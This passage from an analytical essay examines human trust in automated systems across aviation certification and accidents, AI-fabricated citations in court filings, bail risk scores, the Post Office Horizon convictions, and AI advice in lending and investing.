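Engineers therefore argue mainly from the design. Two independent units that each fail once in about 32,000 hours should both fail in the same hour only about once in a billion hours. Manufacturers must also assume that any single part will fail, however unlikely, and show that the result would not be catastrophic. The FAA does not normally accept a calculated probability alone, because the assumptions behind it may be wrong.

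The FAA has estimated that certification takes five to nine years for a new type of aircraft and three to five for a modified one. *Congress Seeks to Streamline Advanced Air Mobility Certification* (Inman, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) describes a bipartisan bill that would speed up the process for electric air taxis and similar aircraft. Customers may already own equipment that they cannot use until the FAA approves it. When the FAA approved an automatic landing system for one small turboprop on 30 September 2026, the decision activated the system on aircraft already delivered (Comoglio, 2026, *FAA Certifies Garmin Autoland for Epic E1000 AX Turboprop*).

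It is hard to say how much of this delay comes from excessive distrust. Airliners are very safe, which suggests that the scrutiny helps, but nobody knows how safe they would be with two years less of it.

### Warnings that crews stopped believing

The ground-proximity warning device that pilots denounced in the 1970s measured the aircraft's height above the ground directly below. It could not detect a mountain ahead, so some of its warnings came late, and it also sounded on safe approaches. Crews learned to doubt it. In 1983 an Avianca Boeing 747 approaching Madrid flew into hills while the device was sounding its "pull up" warning. The captain responded only with "bueno, bueno", roughly "OK, OK", and 181 people died.

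Suppose one flight in a million is about to hit the ground, and the device also sounds on one safe flight in 1,000. Crews will then hear about 1,000 false warnings for every true one, so they have good reason to doubt each warning. The sensible rule is still to climb first and look for the reason afterwards. If an unnecessary climb costs $1,000 in fuel and delay, 1,000 of them cost $1 million, far less than one crash.

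In the 1990s engineers developed a version of the ground proximity warning system that compares the aircraft's position with a stored map of the terrain. It gives earlier warnings and far fewer false ones, and the FAA required it on US airliners by 2005. Crashes into terrain became rare among airliners that carried it. Crews also seem to have become more willing to obey the warnings, but the accident figures can't prove that, because earlier warnings would save some aircraft even if crews trusted them no more than before.

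Pilots' old doubts about terrain warnings can also return. In 2012, the crew of a Sukhoi Superjet on a demonstration flight in Indonesia received repeated terrain warnings. Indonesian investigators found that the captain had switched the warning system off because he thought its map was faulty. The aircraft hit a mountain, killing all 45 people on board.

### The Überlingen collision

On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were on converging paths at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, in southern Germany. Both carried a collision-avoidance system. When two of these systems detect a risk of collision, they exchange signals so that one crew is instructed to climb and the other to descend. The events can be reconstructed to the second from the flight recorders.

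| Seconds before the collision | What happened |
|---|---|
| 50 | Both crews heard an automatic alert about nearby traffic. |
| 43 | The air traffic controller told the Tupolev crew to descend quickly. |
| 36 | The Tupolev was beginning to descend when its crew received an automatic instruction to climb. The Boeing crew received one to descend, and obeyed. |
| 29 | The controller repeated the order to descend, and the Tupolev crew acknowledged it. |
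| 8 | The Tupolev crew received an automatic instruction to climb faster, but kept descending. |
| 0 | The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet. |

One of the Tupolev's pilots pointed out that the system was telling them to climb, and another answered that the controller was guiding them down. The controller did not know about either automatic instruction. The journalist Learmount suggests that the controller's repeated order to descend may have confirmed the crew's decision. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigation agency BFU, records 71 deaths.

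The danger at Überlingen came from one crew trusting the machine while the other trusted the controller. MiGFlug's *Überlingen* reports the investigators' conclusion that the aircraft would not have collided if both crews had obeyed their collision-avoidance systems. The aircraft would probably also have missed each other if both crews had ignored the systems, because the Tupolev would have been about 1,100 feet below the Boeing at the moment of the collision if the Boeing had stayed level at 36,000 feet.

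The rules had not made clear whether pilots should follow the automatic instruction or the controller's. A guide for pilots described the system as a "back-up" to air traffic control, which a crew could reasonably read as putting the controller first. Japanese investigators who examined a 2001 near-collision with the same kind of conflict also asked for a clear rule. In November 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, gave the automatic instruction priority over the controller's.

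The order made clear what pilots should do, but not all of them did it. In 2007, Kuchar and Drumm, engineers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, published radar data from the Boston area. When pilots were told to climb, about a quarter moved the wrong way, and only 13% responded as quickly and firmly as the system's design assumed. Some may have had good reason, such as seeing the other aircraft.

### When pilots rely on automation too much

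Mosier and colleagues (1998) tested 25 airline pilots in a simulator with automation that sometimes failed. The pilots missed about 55% of the failures that affected the flight, such as an altitude change that had not loaded correctly. Later, an engine fire warning appeared while the other engine instruments stayed normal. All 21 pilots who received the warning shut the engine down, even though pilots said in a questionnaire that such a message was not enough to diagnose a fire. About two thirds of the 21 later remembered at least one other sign of fire that had not been there.

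Shutting down an engine after a fire warning is close to what pilots learn to do, and airliners can fly with one engine out, so the decision was less reckless than it sounds. The false memories are more worrying, because a pilot who wrongly remembers checking will tell an investigator or employer that human review worked. Telling pilots that they would be accountable for their performance made no significant difference, although those who already felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors. In a 2001 follow-up study, crews of two did about as badly as pilots flying alone.

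Air France flight 447 shows a different danger of relying on automation. In June 2009, ice crystals blocked the airspeed sensors of an Airbus A330 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. One pilot pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but the crew never mentioned it. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

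French investigators found that the pilots had not been trained to fly the aircraft manually at high altitude with unreliable airspeed. The displays made matters worse, because the stall warning stopped when the measured speed became so low that the computer rejected it, and came back when a pilot correctly lowered the nose. At times, other cues on the screen indicated that they should raise it. So after years in which the autopilot had done nearly all such flying, the crew may have relied too much on one display and disregarded a correct warning.

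Regulators have found the same weakness more widely. In 2013 the FAA warned airlines that manual flying errors were increasing and that constant use of the autopilot could make pilots slower to recover from an emergency. Three years later the US Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA could not tell how often airline pilots flew by hand. An experiment by Casner and colleagues (2014) suggests that some skills fade more than others. Without automation, sixteen Boeing 747 pilots could still control the aircraft and scan the instruments fairly well, but many struggled to keep track of their position and recognise failed instruments, which are skills a person needs to notice that a machine is wrong.

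### A regulator that doubted too little

A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both cases, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, flight-control software that repeatedly pushed the nose down. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, despite the principle that no single failure may be catastrophic.

Boeing's safety assessment had classified an unwanted activation in normal flight as major, two levels below catastrophic in the table above. That classification depended on pilots recognising the problem and responding within about four seconds. A committee of the US House of Representatives reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had called the result catastrophic.

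The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf. During development, Boeing roughly quadrupled how far MCAS could move the tail per activation, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. Key FAA engineers later told the inspector general that they had not known about the increase. An international panel of regulators concluded in 2019 that the FAA had not adequately understood MCAS.

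The FAA's mistake resembles accepting a machine's output unchecked, except that the output came from a manufacturer with a commercial interest in approval. Regulators' doubts came late and suddenly, and they grounded the aircraft for 20 months or more. A 2020 law now requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information, and the FAA's *Submittal and Disclosure of Safety Critical Information by Applicants* (2026) is the current notice on how they must do so. The guidance on failure rates also calls for manufacturers to document how long pilots would take to respond.

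### Rules for machine learning in aircraft

Machine learning does not fit the usual method of certifying software. Engineers normally write down what a program must do, then show that every part of the code meets a written requirement. A learned system instead infers its function from data, as Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. Engineers therefore cannot trace a requirement such as recognising a runway to particular lines of code.

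In Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future*, one industry speaker argues that this hardly matters, because engineers can judge each feature by its behaviour and its effect on safety. That is reasonable for minor failures, but for catastrophic ones, judging by behaviour alone would require the 3 billion hours of testing. Two copies of the same model do not count as independent units, because they would make correlated errors. Designers can partly avoid the problem by pairing the model with a simple conventional program that overrules it outside safe limits.

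The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has gone furthest towards a dedicated set of rules. In a paper for a conference of regulators, EASA (2026) distinguishes AI that assists people (Level 1), AI that acts under human oversight (Level 2) and AI that operates with little or no human intervention (Level 3). Its first proposal, from November 2025, covers Levels 1 and 2. Developers would have to define the conditions in which a system will operate, show that their data represent those conditions, test the system's robustness and monitor it in service. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes the agency as saying it will, for now, rule out systems that keep learning during operation and limit how critical an AI system's task may be.

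These are still proposals. Public comments closed in March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that EASA had yet to respond to them and that a second proposal would apply the framework to particular parts of aviation. In June, the agency published draft guidance on Level 3. A training manager quoted by Halldale says EASA expects to approve no Level 2 systems before 2035, and no systems that people cannot override before 2050. Those dates come from a plan published in 2023, and AI has improved greatly since then.

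In its paper, EASA recognises that operators may trust AI too much or too little, and warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. It proposes that AI tools may need no formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their output. This exemption would let AI speed up much of the engineering around aircraft, if the verification is better than the checking in the pilot experiments.

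The FAA has no comparable set of rules and prefers to work case by case. Its *Technical Discipline* page says traditional design assurance cannot guarantee the safety of machine-learning systems. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report in the US government's transport library, still describes uncertainty about how to certify them. Industry standards are slow too. A joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE began work in 2019, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* page gives 31 December 2026 as the target date for the committee's main standard.

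AI on the ground has moved much faster. The FAA introduced SMART, a tool that predicts congestion and recommends schedule changes, around Washington on 21 September 2026 and extended it to all 22 US en-route control centres 50 days later. Twenty-four members of Congress complained that they had seen no substantive evidence that the tool had been properly validated (Ryan, 2026, *Lawmakers Question FAA’s Nationwide AI Rollout*). An earlier letter relayed reports that some safety staff had heard of the launch only days before, or not at all (Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez, 2026).

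The FAA defends SMART by saying it does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system. The Jerusalem Post's *US lawmakers raise alarm at national use of FAA AI aviation tool* reports that the transport secretary called it essentially "dumb AI" and said controllers remain in charge. An error in a schedule is also much less dangerous than one in a flight-control system. But if staff start accepting the recommendations routinely, the tool will influence traffic more than its advisory label suggests.

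AI may shorten certification itself. Daleo (2026), in *Bedford*, reports that the FAA is exploring its use in certifying novel aircraft.

### What carries over to general-purpose AI

Aviation's slow approvals depend on circumstances that most uses of AI lack. Airbus and Boeing build most of the world's large airliners, so regulators can spend years on each design. AI companies release new models every few months, and customers put the same model to thousands of uses. EASA's demand that developers define a system's operating conditions makes sense for a program that recognises runways, but a general chatbot has no fixed set of conditions to define.

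Aviation also learns from its failures unusually well. Investigators reconstructed the Überlingen collision second by second, and regulators changed the rule within 17 months. When a chatbot gives someone bad financial advice, usually nobody investigates, and the person may never find out. Approved aircraft systems also change slowly, so a pilot's experience with a warning device stays relevant for years. An update to an AI model can remove familiar errors and introduce new ones, which can leave users trusting it too much or too little.

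The lesson from ground-proximity warnings should carry over more easily, because people stop paying attention to any tool whose alarms are mostly false, including software that flags fraud or disease. An organisation can also decide in advance whether staff should follow the person or the machine when the two disagree, as aviation did after Überlingen. Giving the machine priority works best when it has a narrow task, a known record and information the person lacks. If staff had to follow a general-purpose model on every question, the organisation would repeat the model's errors.

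The 737 MAX may be the closest parallel for AI regulators, who also depend on developers for much of their evidence. Pre-approval provides little protection if the developer runs the tests, chooses the assumptions and does not report later changes.

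## Do courts and lawyers stop false AI output?

In the 737 MAX case, the company that wanted approval also supplied most of the evidence. In a lawsuit, by contrast, each side has a reason to look for mistakes in the other's filings, and a judge can punish anyone who misleads the court. If institutional scepticism stops false AI output anywhere, it should do so in court. A common error is also easy to find. A language model asked for legal support may invent a precedent, an earlier decision cited as authority, but anyone with a legal database can look up the name and see that the case doesn't exist.

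Lawyers have had plenty of warning about false AI output. In June 2023 a New York judge sanctioned lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for citing cases that ChatGPT had invented, and news outlets around the world reported it.

### What the record of fake citations covers

In April 2025, Damien Charlotin, a researcher who teaches law and data analysis in Paris, set up a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that a party relied on material an AI system had made up. It held 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Charlotin leaves out cases where only an opponent made the accusation, but he includes some decisions in which nobody confirmed that AI was the source.

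The database therefore counts errors that someone noticed and a judge then wrote about. It misses fabrications that nobody caught, that a lawyer withdrew in time, or that a judge ignored. Even the caught errors are hard to count. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that in early June 2026 Charlotin listed 1,058 US cases, while the legal research services Lexis and Westlaw had attached warnings to 889 and 797. About 60% of the 1,058 involved people representing themselves, and the rest involved lawyers. The share of people without a lawyer is similar (64%) in Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), but that list includes suspected and disputed cases.

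Charlotin thinks the problem is small relative to the volume of litigation. *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* (2026), by Clio, which sells software to law firms, counts about 955 documented cases involving AI hallucinations among the roughly 40 million cases US courts have received since January 2023, or one in 42,000. That ratio understates how often AI puts false law into court documents, because many of the 40 million cases ended without anyone filing a legal argument, and the 955 include only those that courts caught.

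A better comparison would be with the number of filings that people wrote with AI, but nobody knows that number. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the 2026 complaints that researchers examined from Santa Clara County, California. The same researchers found that a detector flagged from 10% to 98% of these complaints, depending on its settings.

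### Why the count fell in 2026

The database has 462 cases from the first quarter of 2026, 435 from the second and 376 from the third. It had another 117 from the fourth quarter by 23 November. Charlotin attributes the fall largely to better AI models and tools.

Some of the fall may disappear as Charlotin finds more decisions. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 on 29 December 2025. Without the 2026 cases, the latest total is 944, so the count for earlier years has grown by about a third. The count for the third quarter of 2026 would need to grow by only 23% to match the first quarter's. Charlotin may also find more first-quarter cases, but he has already had longer to look for them.

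A second comparison confirms the delay but not its size. The database held 2,184 cases on 10 October, according to the software vendor Vaquill (2026), and gained 150 more by 23 November. At most 117 of the added cases came from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 came from earlier quarters.

Evidence that models have improved is mixed. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a comparison of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of invented citations did not fall consistently, and GPT-5.1 did worse than the best mid-2024 version of GPT-4o. GPT-5.1 dates from late 2025, so newer models could still have contributed to the fall. Lawyers may also have switched from general-purpose models to legal research products that retrieve real documents before answering, which would reduce errors even if neither type of tool improved. In one test, such products still gave false information on 17%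 to 33% of queries, but in a separate test, general-purpose models did so at least 58% of the time.

Courts have also raised the penalties. In April 2025 a New York judge put the usual range at $1,500 to $5,000. In March 2026 a federal court ordered a lawyer in Oregon to pay $109,700 in sanctions and costs, according to Michigan Public's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026). The same month, the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, fined two lawyers $15,000 each for more than two dozen false or misrepresented citations, saying that smaller fines had not worked. ComplexDiscovery's *The AI Sanction Wave* (2026) notes that the court did not say whether AI had produced the citations.

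A larger penalty gives lawyers more reason to check AI citations. Suppose an AI draft has a 10% chance of containing a made-up case, and courts catch half of the made-up cases that lawyers file. Looking up every citation would reveal the made-up case but takes an hour of the lawyer's time, worth $300. Checking then pays only if getting caught costs the lawyer more than $300 ÷ (0.1 × 0.5), or $6,000. The older fines are below that, and the Oregon order is far above it. A lawyer who gets caught may also lose clients, so a smaller fine can be enough for anyone who thinks about the risk.

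Deterrence is uneven, however. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes an appeal in which the Seventh Circuit only reminded a lawyer to take care, although a dissenting judge wanted sanctions for what he called an "astonishing number" of bad citations. People who represent themselves are also less likely to hear about fines on lawyers. If sanctions explain the fall, cases involving lawyers should have dropped more than cases involving self-represented people, but the quarterly totals combine the two groups, so they can't be used to check this. Decisions can come months after the filings they discuss, so the March penalties can explain little of the drop in the second quarter.

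The errors may be changing. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the Fifth Circuit, another federal appeals court, observed that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or statements of law. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, argue that misrepresenting a real decision amounts to relying on made-up law, just as inventing one does. Misrepresentation is harder to catch, because a lookup can show that a case does not exist, but someone has to read a real decision to find a misstatement of it. If a lookup takes 3 minutes and reading takes 30, checking a brief with 40 citations takes 2 hours by lookup and 20 hours by reading. Opponents and judges will check less often when they have to read the decisions, so fewer errors could be recorded while the amount of false law in court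 documents stays the same.

Of these explanations, only the recording delay can be estimated from the published counts, and it could account for most of the fall up to September. The fourth-quarter figure is the lowest, but later additions will probably change it the most.

### Prosecutors and lawyers who passed on inventions

In July 2026 the Crown Prosecution Service, the main public prosecutor in England and Wales, admitted that it had put two AI-generated cases before the High Court in an extradition appeal (LawFuel, *Prosecution Lawyers to Apologise for Robot-Written Legal Submissions*, 2026). The errors came to light before the hearing and did not affect the judgment.

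A second CPS case reached the High Court in October. A senior prosecutor had decided to continue prosecuting a child for a rape allegedly committed at the age of 11, and her written record of that decision cited three times a 2024 precedent, *R v J*, that does not exist. She said she had meant *R v JTB*, a real decision from 2009, but the child's lawyers argued that it did not support the principles she had drawn from it. Rose (2026) reports in *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* that the judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory" but found that the error made no difference to the outcome. The court did not say how the citation came about, so AI may not have been involved.

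The *R v J* error was in a record of an official's reasoning. No opposing party reviews such a record before the official acts on it, and a court may see it only if the person affected challenges the decision. Public bodies make many decisions this way, so the courts and opposing lawyers who catch false citations in briefs may miss them in much of the government's own work.

Some lawyers kept filing invented cases after they were caught. In a New York foreclosure appeal, the opposing lawyers found six fake cases in the opening brief. The lawyer who filed it called them citation or formatting errors and then filed more, 23 in all, according to NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage*. Masnick (2026) describes lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, a US campaign group, whose corrected brief also contained fake cases. In February the Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 for invented citations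 and for evasive answers when the court asked about them, according to Coale's (2026) *Fifth Circuit Sanctions Opinion Gives Practical Advice for AI Use*. In the chatbot experiments by Jones and colleagues, people relied less on AI after learning of its mistakes. These lawyers had also learned of AI's mistakes, but a deadline or embarrassment may have mattered more. They are extreme examples, and lawyers who became more careful after a mistake would not appear in such reports.

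Opponents do not always catch the errors either. In the year to June 2026, courts admonished lawyers for failing to spot and report fake citations in the other side's filings, according to an *ABA Journal* article that Currier (2026) quotes. An opponent who expects to win anyway has little reason to pay for a thorough check. Courts can change that by making the offender cover the cost. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a federal judge in a Massachusetts insurance dispute barred a lawyer from the case and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's legal costs.

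None of this seems to have kept AI out of the courts. The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution* describes a study by researchers at MIT and the University of Southern California that found AI-generated text in about one in five federal complaints. Lawsuits by people without a lawyer have nearly doubled since ChatGPT became popular, though the timing alone does not show that AI caused the increase.

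### Judges who use AI

More filings mean more reading for judges, many of whom now use AI themselves. In December 2025 a team led by Daniel Linna and V.S. Subrahmanian of Northwestern University surveyed a random sample of 502 US federal judges, and 112 replied. The results appeared in the *Sedona Conference Journal* in March 2026. ComplexDiscovery reports that 61.6% of respondents had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4% used one daily or weekly. The most common uses were legal research (30%) and document review (15.5%).

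With 112 replies, chance alone could move the main figure by about nine percentage points either way. Nonresponse adds more uncertainty, since more than three quarters of the judges did not answer. If none of those judges used AI, the share would be 69 out of 502, or about 14%. Use could also be higher than reported, because a judge who uses AI may not want to admit it.

Lawyers' use of AI for legal research has led to sanctions, yet 45.5% of the judges surveyed said their court's administration had given them no AI training. By the end of 2025, the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee had criticised two federal judges for issuing faulty rulings after AI errors. A judge's mistake can also do more damage than a lawyer's, because a ruling binds the parties and appealing it takes money and time. The survey shows that judges use AI, but not that they rely on it too much, because it did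 not measure how often they check the output.

### Risk scores in bail and sentencing

Judges have a longer record with risk scores, an older kind of machine advice. After an arrest, a judge often decides whether the person can go home before trial and whether they must first pay cash bail. Many US courts give the judge a score that estimates how likely the person is to miss a court date or be arrested again. A formula calculates it from facts such as the person's age and criminal record.

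Kentucky made such a score a mandatory part of the bail decision in 2011, with release without payment as the default for people at low or moderate risk. Judges could override this default. Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, examined more than a million criminal cases from the state. If judges had followed the recommendations, about nine in ten defendants would have been released immediately without payment, but only about three in ten were granted this at the first decision. The law initially changed how judges set bail and slightly increased the share of people released, but the effect faded as judges returned to their old habits.

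The radiologists with the lung-clot tool, by contrast, overrode fewer of its alerts over time. A radiologist can sometimes learn from a later scan that the tool was right. Judges may read in the newspaper about a new crime by someone they released, but they never find out whether a person they kept in jail would have come back to court. Experience therefore gives them more reasons to regret leniency than detention. Stevenson also found that missed court dates and new offences rose along with releases, so some of the judges' caution may have been reasonable.

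Overrides can also be unfair. *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (Albright, 2019) found that Kentucky judges were more likely to override the lenient default for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar moderate scores.

Judges in Virginia also appeared to use risk scores less over time when sentencing felonies, according to Stevenson and Doleac's *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*. Defendants with high scores received longer sentences and those with low scores shorter ones, but reoffending did not clearly fall. Judges departed from the scores partly because they tend to treat youth as a reason for leniency, while the formula gave young people high scores because they are more likely to reoffend. A judge who overrides a score because the defendant is young may fully accept its prediction.

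*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) reports the best test of whether a score changes decisions, a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. Judges saw the score and its recommendation in 948 of 1,891 cases, chosen at random. Their choices between cash bail and release on a signed promise matched the recommendation in about 70% of cases without the score and about 76% with it. So the score altered roughly one decision in 17, and judges who saw it still went against it about a quarter of the time. The researchers found little overall effect on the decisions or on what the defendants did afterwards.

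The formula was apparently no better than the judges, so its low rate of influence was not a loss. *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (2024), a later analysis of the same trial by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, found that seeing the recommendation did not make decisions about cash bail more accurate. Following the formula alone would have made them less accurate, because it recommended cash bail too often. The judges' overrides in Dane County therefore look more like sound judgement than algorithm aversion. The comparison depends on statistical assumptions, though, because nobody can observe what a defendant would have done if the judge had decided differently.

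### The Post Office convictions

British courts made the opposite mistake with Horizon, an accounting system that Fujitsu supplied to the Post Office. From 1999 the system showed money missing at many branches, and the Post Office held the sub-postmasters who ran those branches responsible. Between 1999 and 2015 courts convicted more than 900 people of offences such as theft and false accounting in cases linked to Horizon. The Post Office brought about 700 of the prosecutions.

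One of the sub-postmasters was Seema Misra. In 2010 a jury convicted her of stealing about £75,000. She was pregnant when the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison. Her lawyers had argued that Horizon might be at fault. Staff at the Post Office and Fujitsu knew of a bug that could make branch accounts wrong, but nobody told the defence. In 2019 the High Court found that errors in Horizon could create false shortfalls and had done so many times. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, including hers, in April 2021, and in May 2024 Parliament passed a law that quashed hundreds more.

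A legal presumption had made such cases harder to defend. Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working properly unless someone offers evidence that it was not. Previously, a 1984 law had required anyone relying on a computer record in a criminal trial to show that the computer was operating properly. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform, recommended abolishing that requirement because it thought the proof was burdensome and that most computer errors were either immediately detectable or came from people entering wrong data. Parliament repealed the requirement in 1999, shortly before the Horizon prosecutions multiplied.

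The presumption that computers work properly holds for most computers most of the time, but a court needs to know how often a shortfall in the accounts is real. That rate can be far below the system's overall accuracy, because prosecutors don't choose cases at random. In a hypothetical year, an accounting system used by 10,000 branches produces a false shortfall at 50 of them, and sub-postmasters at another 50 steal. The system is right about 99.5% of the branches, but half of the people questioned about missing money are innocent.

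The presumption also puts the burden on the person least able to meet it. A sub-postmaster could not inspect Horizon's code or Fujitsu's list of known bugs, and without them could offer little evidence that the system was faulty. In *Recommendations for the Probity of Computer Evidence* (2021), a group of lawyers and computer scientists led by Paul Marshall proposed that the party relying on a system should first have to disclose the system's known errors, security checks and record of changes. If these disclosures raised doubts, that party would have to prove that the evidence was reliable.

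Reform has moved slowly. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice opened a call for evidence on whether to change the presumption. The ministry aimed to cover software-generated evidence, such as Horizon's accounts, but not ordinary digital material such as text messages and photographs. The call closed on 15 April 2025 with the presumption still in force.

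## Does scepticism limit automated decisions in finance?

Financial firms usually discover a system's mistakes sooner than the courts discovered Horizon's, though the delay varies by business. A trading firm can see a loss within seconds, while a lender waits months for borrowers to miss payments, and a saver may not know for decades whether pension advice was good. Hesitating also costs a trader money on the next order, while a saver loses little by thinking for another week. If speed and competition overcome distrust, we would expect people to have the least say over machines in trading and the most in personal investing.

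### Pension savers meet an AI's recommendation

In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 400 South Korean employees to divide a hypothetical pension balance among eleven investment products. Each person then saw one of two AI-recommended portfolios, one riskier and one more cautious, and could revise their own. A bonus of up to 30,000 won (roughly $20) depended on how their final portfolio performed in a simulation.

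After seeing the AI's recommendation, 81% of participants changed their portfolios. Of these, 95% moved towards the recommendation, on average about halfway. Overall, about 37% of the difference between the riskier and the cautious recommendations showed up in people's final choices. For example, the riskier one put 30% of the money into one volatile product, and the cautious one put in 5%. If the 37% applied equally to every product, people who saw the riskier recommendation would end up with about 9 percentage points more in that product than people who saw the cautious one. Adding a short explanation made no detectable difference.

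The experiment cannot show whether people would have followed a human adviser more closely, because all the advice was labelled as coming from AI. As a rough benchmark, people in the meta-analysis of advice experiments typically gave a neutrally described adviser a weight of 0.37. The two measures differ, but their values are similar, which suggests that savers treated the AI much like any other adviser.

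Some savers were too confident in their own choices. About 27% believed that their original portfolio offered both a higher return and a lower risk than the AI's, but this was true of only about 3%. Still, moving only halfway was not necessarily a mistake. The researchers detected no difference in return for the risk taken between people who saw the riskier advice and those who saw the cautious advice. The advice was also somewhat arbitrary. Two 2024 OpenAI models produced the two portfolios from the same information, and each portfolio was only its model's most common answer in 100 attempts, appearing 32 times for one model and 16 for the other.

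### The same advice with a banker behind it

In a field experiment at a large German savings bank, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025, *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*) compared AI advice with human advice. They trained a model to predict whether personal loans would default, and 27 of the bank's advisers used its risk ratings to write their own recommendations. In autumn 2021, the researchers offered 130 customers the chance to invest in ten of these loans. One group received the AI's advice, a second received advice from an adviser who had worked with the AI, and a third received the adviser's advice without being told that AI had played a part.

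On the four loans where the AI and the banker gave identical advice, customers' final decisions matched it 79% of the time when a banker was involved and 68% when it came from the AI alone. The gap was larger for riskier loans. Customers were about as likely to follow the banker whether or not they knew about the AI, which suggests that they mainly wanted a person to be involved and did not mind the AI being involved too.

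The bankers had not made the advice detectably more accurate. A later online experiment suggested that people followed the bankers because a human adviser made them feel more comfortable. In it, 71% of final decisions matched the advice when a banker was involved and 65% when one was not, although everyone learned that the advice was right about 70% of the time. Since the banker's appeal did not depend on better advice, a banker would probably make people more willing to follow bad advice too.

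Banks can therefore overcome some distrust by paying for a person's involvement. Suppose a bank earns €20 each time a customer follows a recommendation. Raising acceptance from 68% to 79% brings in another €2.20 per customer, so a banker's involvement is worthwhile if it costs less than that. A banker who spends ten minutes with each customer would cost more, but one who approves a recommendation for thousands of customers could cost almost nothing per person. The customers in the experiment received advice approved in this second way.

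There is little evidence on how many people use automated investment services. Yang and colleagues cite a survey by the US investment company Vanguard that put AI-based advice at 23% of the market in 2022. Vanguard sells such advice itself, and one of its services combines it with access to human advisers. A count that includes mixed services would overstate how many customers rely on automated advice alone. The figure also predates most people's use of chatbots, which savers can consult without buying an investment service.

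### When lenders change the machine's terms

Suppliers often let business customers pay weeks after delivery, which makes the suppliers lenders. In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) studied 428 such lenders that used credit limits recommended by a machine-learning system. At the end of November 2018, a random half received a slider to raise or lower each limit if they had information about the customer that the system lacked. The other half could still depart from the recommendations, but many of their employers restricted this.

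The system did not record how often lenders moved the slider, so the researchers compared the recommended limits with the amounts actually lent. The gap grew 18% more among lenders with the slider. These lenders made many small cuts and fewer, larger increases, and their total lending did not detectably change. Over the next two months, they had a 13% larger reduction in payments that became overdue.

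The improvement came from private companies without social media accounts, about which the machine probably had the least information. When many suppliers were competing for a customer's business, lenders with the slider had worse payment results. However, their total orders grew more than other lenders' did, so they may have knowingly accepted some late payments to win sales. A model that predicts only late payment would count such a decision as a mistake. The test lasted only two months, and Costello sat on the advisory board of the company that ran the system.

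Competition has even brought people back into automated lending. A Chinese lender to small businesses let AI decide every application from 2021 until mid-2023, then gave loan officers the final say. A 24% cap on interest rates had limited how much the AI could charge risky borrowers. Stronger competition was also pushing the company towards customers it thought officers could judge better by talking to them.

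Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, examined 18,490 loans that the company approved in 2024. On average, officers lent 27% more than the AI recommended, charged 14.5% interest instead of 18.2%, and gave borrowers 25 months to repay instead of 17. The company told the researchers that officers rarely rejected an application the AI had approved. One officer told them "we have better judgement than the model", citing more than ten years of experience.

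Loans earned an average of 13,153 yuan each under the officers' decisions, compared with an estimated 12,109 under the AI's terms, but the officers' changes reduced profit on about 43% of the loans. Most of the difference came from changes to the loan amount. The estimate assumes that borrowers would have defaulted equally often under the AI's terms, which nobody could observe. The company eventually recovered the principal on nearly all its loans, so the researchers could not test whether officers improved default rates. Officers added more value when they recorded facts such as family support for the borrower, and less when they asked for data the AI had already processed.

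*The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) describes a field experiment in which evaluators working with an algorithm made better loan decisions than either did alone. Lu says in Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) that the gain came from a small number of cases in which people corrected the algorithm's mistakes. People were better at finding these mistakes when they could see the algorithm's reasons and notice contradictions between them. Overriding the algorithm too often made decisions worse.

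In car lending, by contrast, an algorithm working alone did better than human underwriters. *Rise of the Machines* reports a randomised experiment in which loans the algorithm approved earned 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate than those the underwriters approved. The two did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but the underwriters did worse on complex and risky ones. The gap was also wider where underwriters' incentives were more likely to conflict with their employer's.

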